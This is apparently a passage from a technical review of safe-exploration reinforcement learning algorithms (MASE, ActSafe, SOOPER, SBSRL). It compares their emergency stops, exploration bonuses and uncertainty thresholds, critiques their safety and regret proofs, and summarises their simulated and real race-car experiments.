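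MASE requires an uncertainty quantifier, a function Γ(s,a) that is at least as large as the error in the estimated cost μ(s,a), with high probability for all states and actions at once. The learner permits an action if μ(s,a) + Γ(s,a) ≤ bₕ. If it reaches a state where no action passes this test, it makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the start. The action that led there earns a penalty in place of its reward:

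penalty = −c / (the smallest Γ among the actions in the new state)

With c = 1, the penalty is −2 if the smallest Γ is 0.5, and −20 if it is 0.05. Early stops therefore incur small penalties, because Γ is still large and a safe action may well have been available. As Γ shrinks, MASE recalculates its stored penalties. The penalty counts as reward, so danger at a later step also lowers the values of the actions leading to it. A look-ahead bonus instead makes actions with uncertain futures more attractive.

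MASE does not need such a bonus because the emergency stop removes the block. In the earlier three-step example, the learner could not choose a = 1 because it might then reach y₁, whose cost was uncertain. If it could make an emergency stop on reaching y₁, before incurring that cost, MASE would permit a = 1 in the first episode. The learner would stop in 1 per cent of episodes. With c = 1 and Γ = 1.7, the average penalty would be about 0.006, compared with a gain in reward of 0.5. But because the learner would never measure the cost of y₁, it would not discover that y₁ is safe and would keep stopping there.

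*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) objects that such an action can in effect pause the system in any state. That is often possible for a rover waiting for help, but not for a skidding car.

Wachi and colleagues prove that MASE stays within the limit with high probability. Their argument that the penalties lead to the best safe policy is less convincing. They choose c so that the penalty for one stop outweighs all the reward in an episode, and conclude that the best policy never causes a stop. This holds if an action is certain to cause a stop. But a penalty of 4 with a probability of 1 per cent lowers the average return by only 0.04, which extra reward can easily offset. The best policy under these penalties may therefore keep relying on the emergency stop indefinitely.

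For costs and values that follow a generalised linear model, Wachi and colleagues also prove regret of order H√(d³K), but count only the episodes after a time t*. By then, the cost estimates must be accurate to within ζ/2, where ζ is the gap between the limit and the best policy's costs. That accuracy requires data in every feature direction, and a learner with a blocked action may never collect it.

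The paper's condition for t* also appears too weak. Γ is C√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where C is the confidence constant, so the smallest eigenvalue of Λ has to reach (2C/ζ)², but the paper requires only 2C/ζ. With C = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the eigenvalue has to reach 40,000 rather than 200.

In the main experiment, simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards in Safety Gym, a standard set of test tasks. Each unsafe step counted as 1 toward a limit of 20 per episode. On two tasks, with five runs each, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode. A learner that ignored safety and two designed to keep only the expected total within the limit exceeded it repeatedly. Sauté RL, which is designed to stay within the limit in every episode, exceeded it occasionally and learned more slowly than MASE. After training, however, MASE earned less reward than the other methods.

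The experiment provides little evidence about foresight. No step can use more than 1 unit of the budget, so MASE permits every action until less than 1 unit is left. A learner could stay within the budget by counting its unsafe steps and stopping in time, without predicting how much any action would use. Wachi and colleagues also report no violations on a simulated grid with a limit at every step.

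### Gathering information before reward

A learner without an emergency stop has to anticipate danger further ahead. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the next state is f(s,a) plus random noise, where f is unknown. A Gaussian process predicts f(s,a) with an uncertainty σ(s,a), and every function within the confidence bounds counts as a plausible model. The learner knows the cost of each state and action, so it is uncertain only about where its actions lead.

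ActSafe evaluates whole policies and admits one if its expected total cost stays within the budget under every plausible model. With a budget of 5, it rejects a policy whose expected cost is 2 under one plausible model and 6 under another, even if the true expected cost is 3. The learner must therefore start with at least one safe policy. In the version that the proof covers, a new policy must also be close to one already certified, much like a new state in SafeMDP.

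For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores reward and runs the admissible policy with the largest expected value of

‖σ(s₁,a₁)‖ + ‖σ(s₂,a₂)‖ + … + ‖σ(s_T,a_T)‖

where T is the number of steps in an episode. It calculates this under whichever plausible model makes the sum largest. An action about which the learner is already certain can therefore be worth taking because of where it leads, as with a look-ahead bonus. The data shrink the set of plausible models, which lets ActSafe admit more policies. After this stage it maximises reward, so it follows the same order as SNO-MDP.

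In the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget. They also prove that the final policy is within ε of the best one the learner can reach in a given number of expansions of the safe set. The number of episodes required grows at least in proportion to T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. The theorem does not limit the reward lost while the learner explores, so it does not bound cumulative regret.

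### Switching back to a known policy

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward from the first episode. It requires a prior policy that is safe but conservative, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the learner adds up two amounts:

cost so far + pessimistic forecast of the cost of this action and of following the prior policy afterwards

If the sum is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses. Suppose the budget is 10, the learner has spent 4 and the forecast for an action is 5. The sum is 9, so the learner can take the action. If it had already spent 6, the sum would be 11 and the prior policy would take over. (SOOPER also gives later costs less weight, which this example ignores.)

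Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable, so SOOPER simulates the prior policy in its average model and adds a multiple of ‖σ(s,a)‖ to the cost of every step. It checks only whether the prior policy could still finish within the budget. The learner can therefore begin an episode with a policy that ActSafe would reject, collect data, and switch to the prior policy in time to stay within the budget.

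To choose its next policy, the learner simulates episodes that end wherever the switch would occur. At that point, it receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid the switch if it can earn more without it. SOOPER also adds a bonus at every simulated step:

(λ_explore + λ_expand) · ‖σ(s,a)‖

The weight λ_explore is for ordinary exploration of reward, and λ_expand is for enlarging the set of policies that the learner can run safely.

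The regret analysis splits the loss in each episode into two parts. The first comes from not yet knowing the best policy for the simulated problem, and the usual optimism argument covers it. The second comes from unnecessary switches to the prior policy. If the learner ran the best safe policy under SOOPER's rule, it would never need to switch, but a pessimistic forecast could still trigger a switch, and the prior policy would then earn less. Wendl and colleagues show that the lost reward is at most a constant times the model's uncertainty. The bonus is large enough to cover it, just as the enlarged bonus in SLUCB-QVI covers the loss from mixing the best action with a safe one. As the model improves, both the bonuses and the number of unnecessary switches fall.

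Regret over N episodes is of order G^(7/2)√N, where G is the most information that about N log N steps can provide about f. Regret is sublinear in N if G grows more slowly than N^(1/7), as it does when f is very smooth.

The proof relies on strong assumptions about the prior policy. The policy's expected cost from every state must be no higher than the best policy's, and it must choose its actions from a truncated normal distribution, so that it takes every available action with some small probability. This provides some data about whatever the best policy does. An instantaneous hard constraint would forbid such a prior policy in any state with an unsafe action.

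### Requiring uncertainty instead of rewarding it

The right weight for an exploration bonus is hard to know in advance, so *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the bonus with a constraint. Its algorithm, SBSRL, runs the policy with the highest predicted reward among the admissible policies whose expected total uncertainty is at least a threshold. The constraint has no effect if the most rewarding admissible policy already meets the threshold, and exploration ends when no admissible policy can meet it.

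The following made-up example compares three admissible policies.

| Policy | Predicted reward | Total uncertainty | Score with bonus weight 0.2 | Score with bonus weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10.2 | 13 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 9.6 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 22 |

With a weight of 0.2, the learner runs A and finds out little. With a weight of 3, it runs C and gives up more than half the reward. With a threshold of 2, it runs B. But the threshold matters too, since the learner would run C at 5 and stop exploring at 7.

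SBSRL also tests safety differently, using M models drawn at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts and adjusted to fit within the confidence bounds as data arrive. It admits a policy only if the expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget under all M models. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably within a small distance ζ of the true f, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining error.

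The proof requires

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, n is the number of state variables, and B limits how far the true f can be from the initial prediction. For each state variable, a random draw stays within ζ of its mean with probability exp(−φ), so φ depends on ζ. With B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 66,000 models for two state variables and about 1.5 billion for four. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 models, so the guarantee does little to explain why they were safe.

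With enough models, SBSRL keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Exploration ends after on the order of G³/ε² episodes, where G is again the most information the data can provide. The final policy is within ε of the best policy that leaves some room in the budget and is connected to the initial safe policies. As with ActSafe, the theorem does not limit the reward lost during exploration. Of these three methods, only SOOPER, which uses a bonus, has a bound on cumulative regret.

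### Experiments in simulation

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with a Gaussian process on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without any safety violations. A version that planned with the average model alone was unsafe, as was OPAX, which explores for information without regard to safety. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either of them.

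For Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions differed. Over ten runs, it had far fewer violations than three other methods but received slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. However, every learner first collected 200,000 steps of data without a penalty for unsafe behaviour, so these results do not show that ActSafe is safe from the first trial.

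ActSafe also did much better than a reward-seeking learner on three tasks where the reward was no guide toward the goal, and it broke the safety limit once. Such tasks are hard for a reward-seeking learner even without a safety limit, so the gain may have come from finding the reward rather than from enlarging the safe set.

SBSRL was safe in all five runs on the same pendulum and cart tasks and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the cost limit only to the average model exceeded that limit on both tasks. On the pendulum task, SBSRL learned faster than ActSafe, which ignored reward for its first three or five episodes. A threshold set too high ended exploration early and reduced the reward, and one set too low slowed learning.

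In the first episode of the pendulum task, the threshold made little difference because the most rewarding policy was already informative. This differs from the three-step example, where the most rewarding permitted action gives no information about the blocked one.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and with two standard methods that have no safety guarantees during learning. They first used five simulated tasks, with prior policies trained on deliberately inaccurate physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also did so. On a Safety Gym task with a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded steps, SOOPER stayed within the budget and earned more reward than all three competitors.

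*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also compares SOOPER with a neural-network version of SBSRL, using 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe algorithms. This is the closest available comparison between a bonus and a threshold, but the two algorithms also test safety differently, so the threshold may not be the reason for the higher reward.

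### Experiments with a race car

The results for MASE and ActSafe come only from simulation, but researchers also ran SOOPER and SBSRL on a real remote-controlled car. The car had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres, and its controller made 60 decisions per second. SOOPER started with a prior policy from a simulator. Over five runs, it roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the safety budget throughout.

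For SBSRL, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. The learner trained on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then drove for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on the initial policy and stayed within the budget. A version that averaged its cost estimates over the ensemble had higher costs. This test used five neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorems do not apply to it.

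These results suggest that caution about costs can work on real hardware. They do not show whether the exploration rules helped, because neither comparison removed the bonus or the threshold while leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

### Rare outcomes and the need for a bonus

In the three-step example, a minimum threshold on uncertainty can remove the block without a bonus. The learner is stuck at a = 0, which earns 0.5, while the more informative a = 0.2 earns only 0.4. Suppose the uncertainty of each choice is the width of the confidence bonus for the cost of yₐ, multiplied by the 1 per cent probability of reaching yₐ. This is zero for a = 0, so any positive threshold rules that choice out. For a = 0.2, it is 0.01 × 0.34 = 0.0034, so a threshold below 0.0034 still allows that choice.

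With a threshold of 0.0025, the learner starts at about a = 0.15. After roughly 1,200 episodes, choosing the largest permitted number earns more than choosing the smallest one that meets the threshold, so the learner moves up and eventually reaches a = 1. With a threshold of 0.001, it starts at about a = 0.06 and takes roughly 22,500 episodes to reach the same point. With a threshold of 0.0035, no permitted number meets the threshold, so exploration ends at once and the learner stays at a = 0.

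The learner therefore does not need an explicit bonus, but it does need some rule that can make it give up reward for information. The rule must also be strong enough for the problem, which depends on how it treats rare outcomes. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL average uncertainty over the states the learner may reach, while the look-ahead bonus in LSVI-NEW uses the largest uncertainty among the possible next states.

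In the example, a bonus on average uncertainty needs a weight of at least about 29.4 to make a = 0.2 more attractive than a = 0, because 29.4 × 0.0034 ≈ 0.1. If the probability of reaching yₐ were one in a million, the weight would have to be about 294,000. For a bonus on the largest uncertainty, a weight of 0.3 is enough whatever the probability, because 0.3 × 0.34 is just over 0.1.

Averaging makes sense for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL because they limit expected total cost. Very rare states seldom block an action under such a limit, so the learner has little need to investigate them, whereas it would need to under an instantaneous hard constraint.

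The experiments with these three methods don't test whether a bonus based on the largest uncertainty is useful under a hard constraint. Wendl and colleagues and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* leave limits on individual states to future work. MASE has a limit at every step, but it avoids the problem by assuming the learner can always stop.
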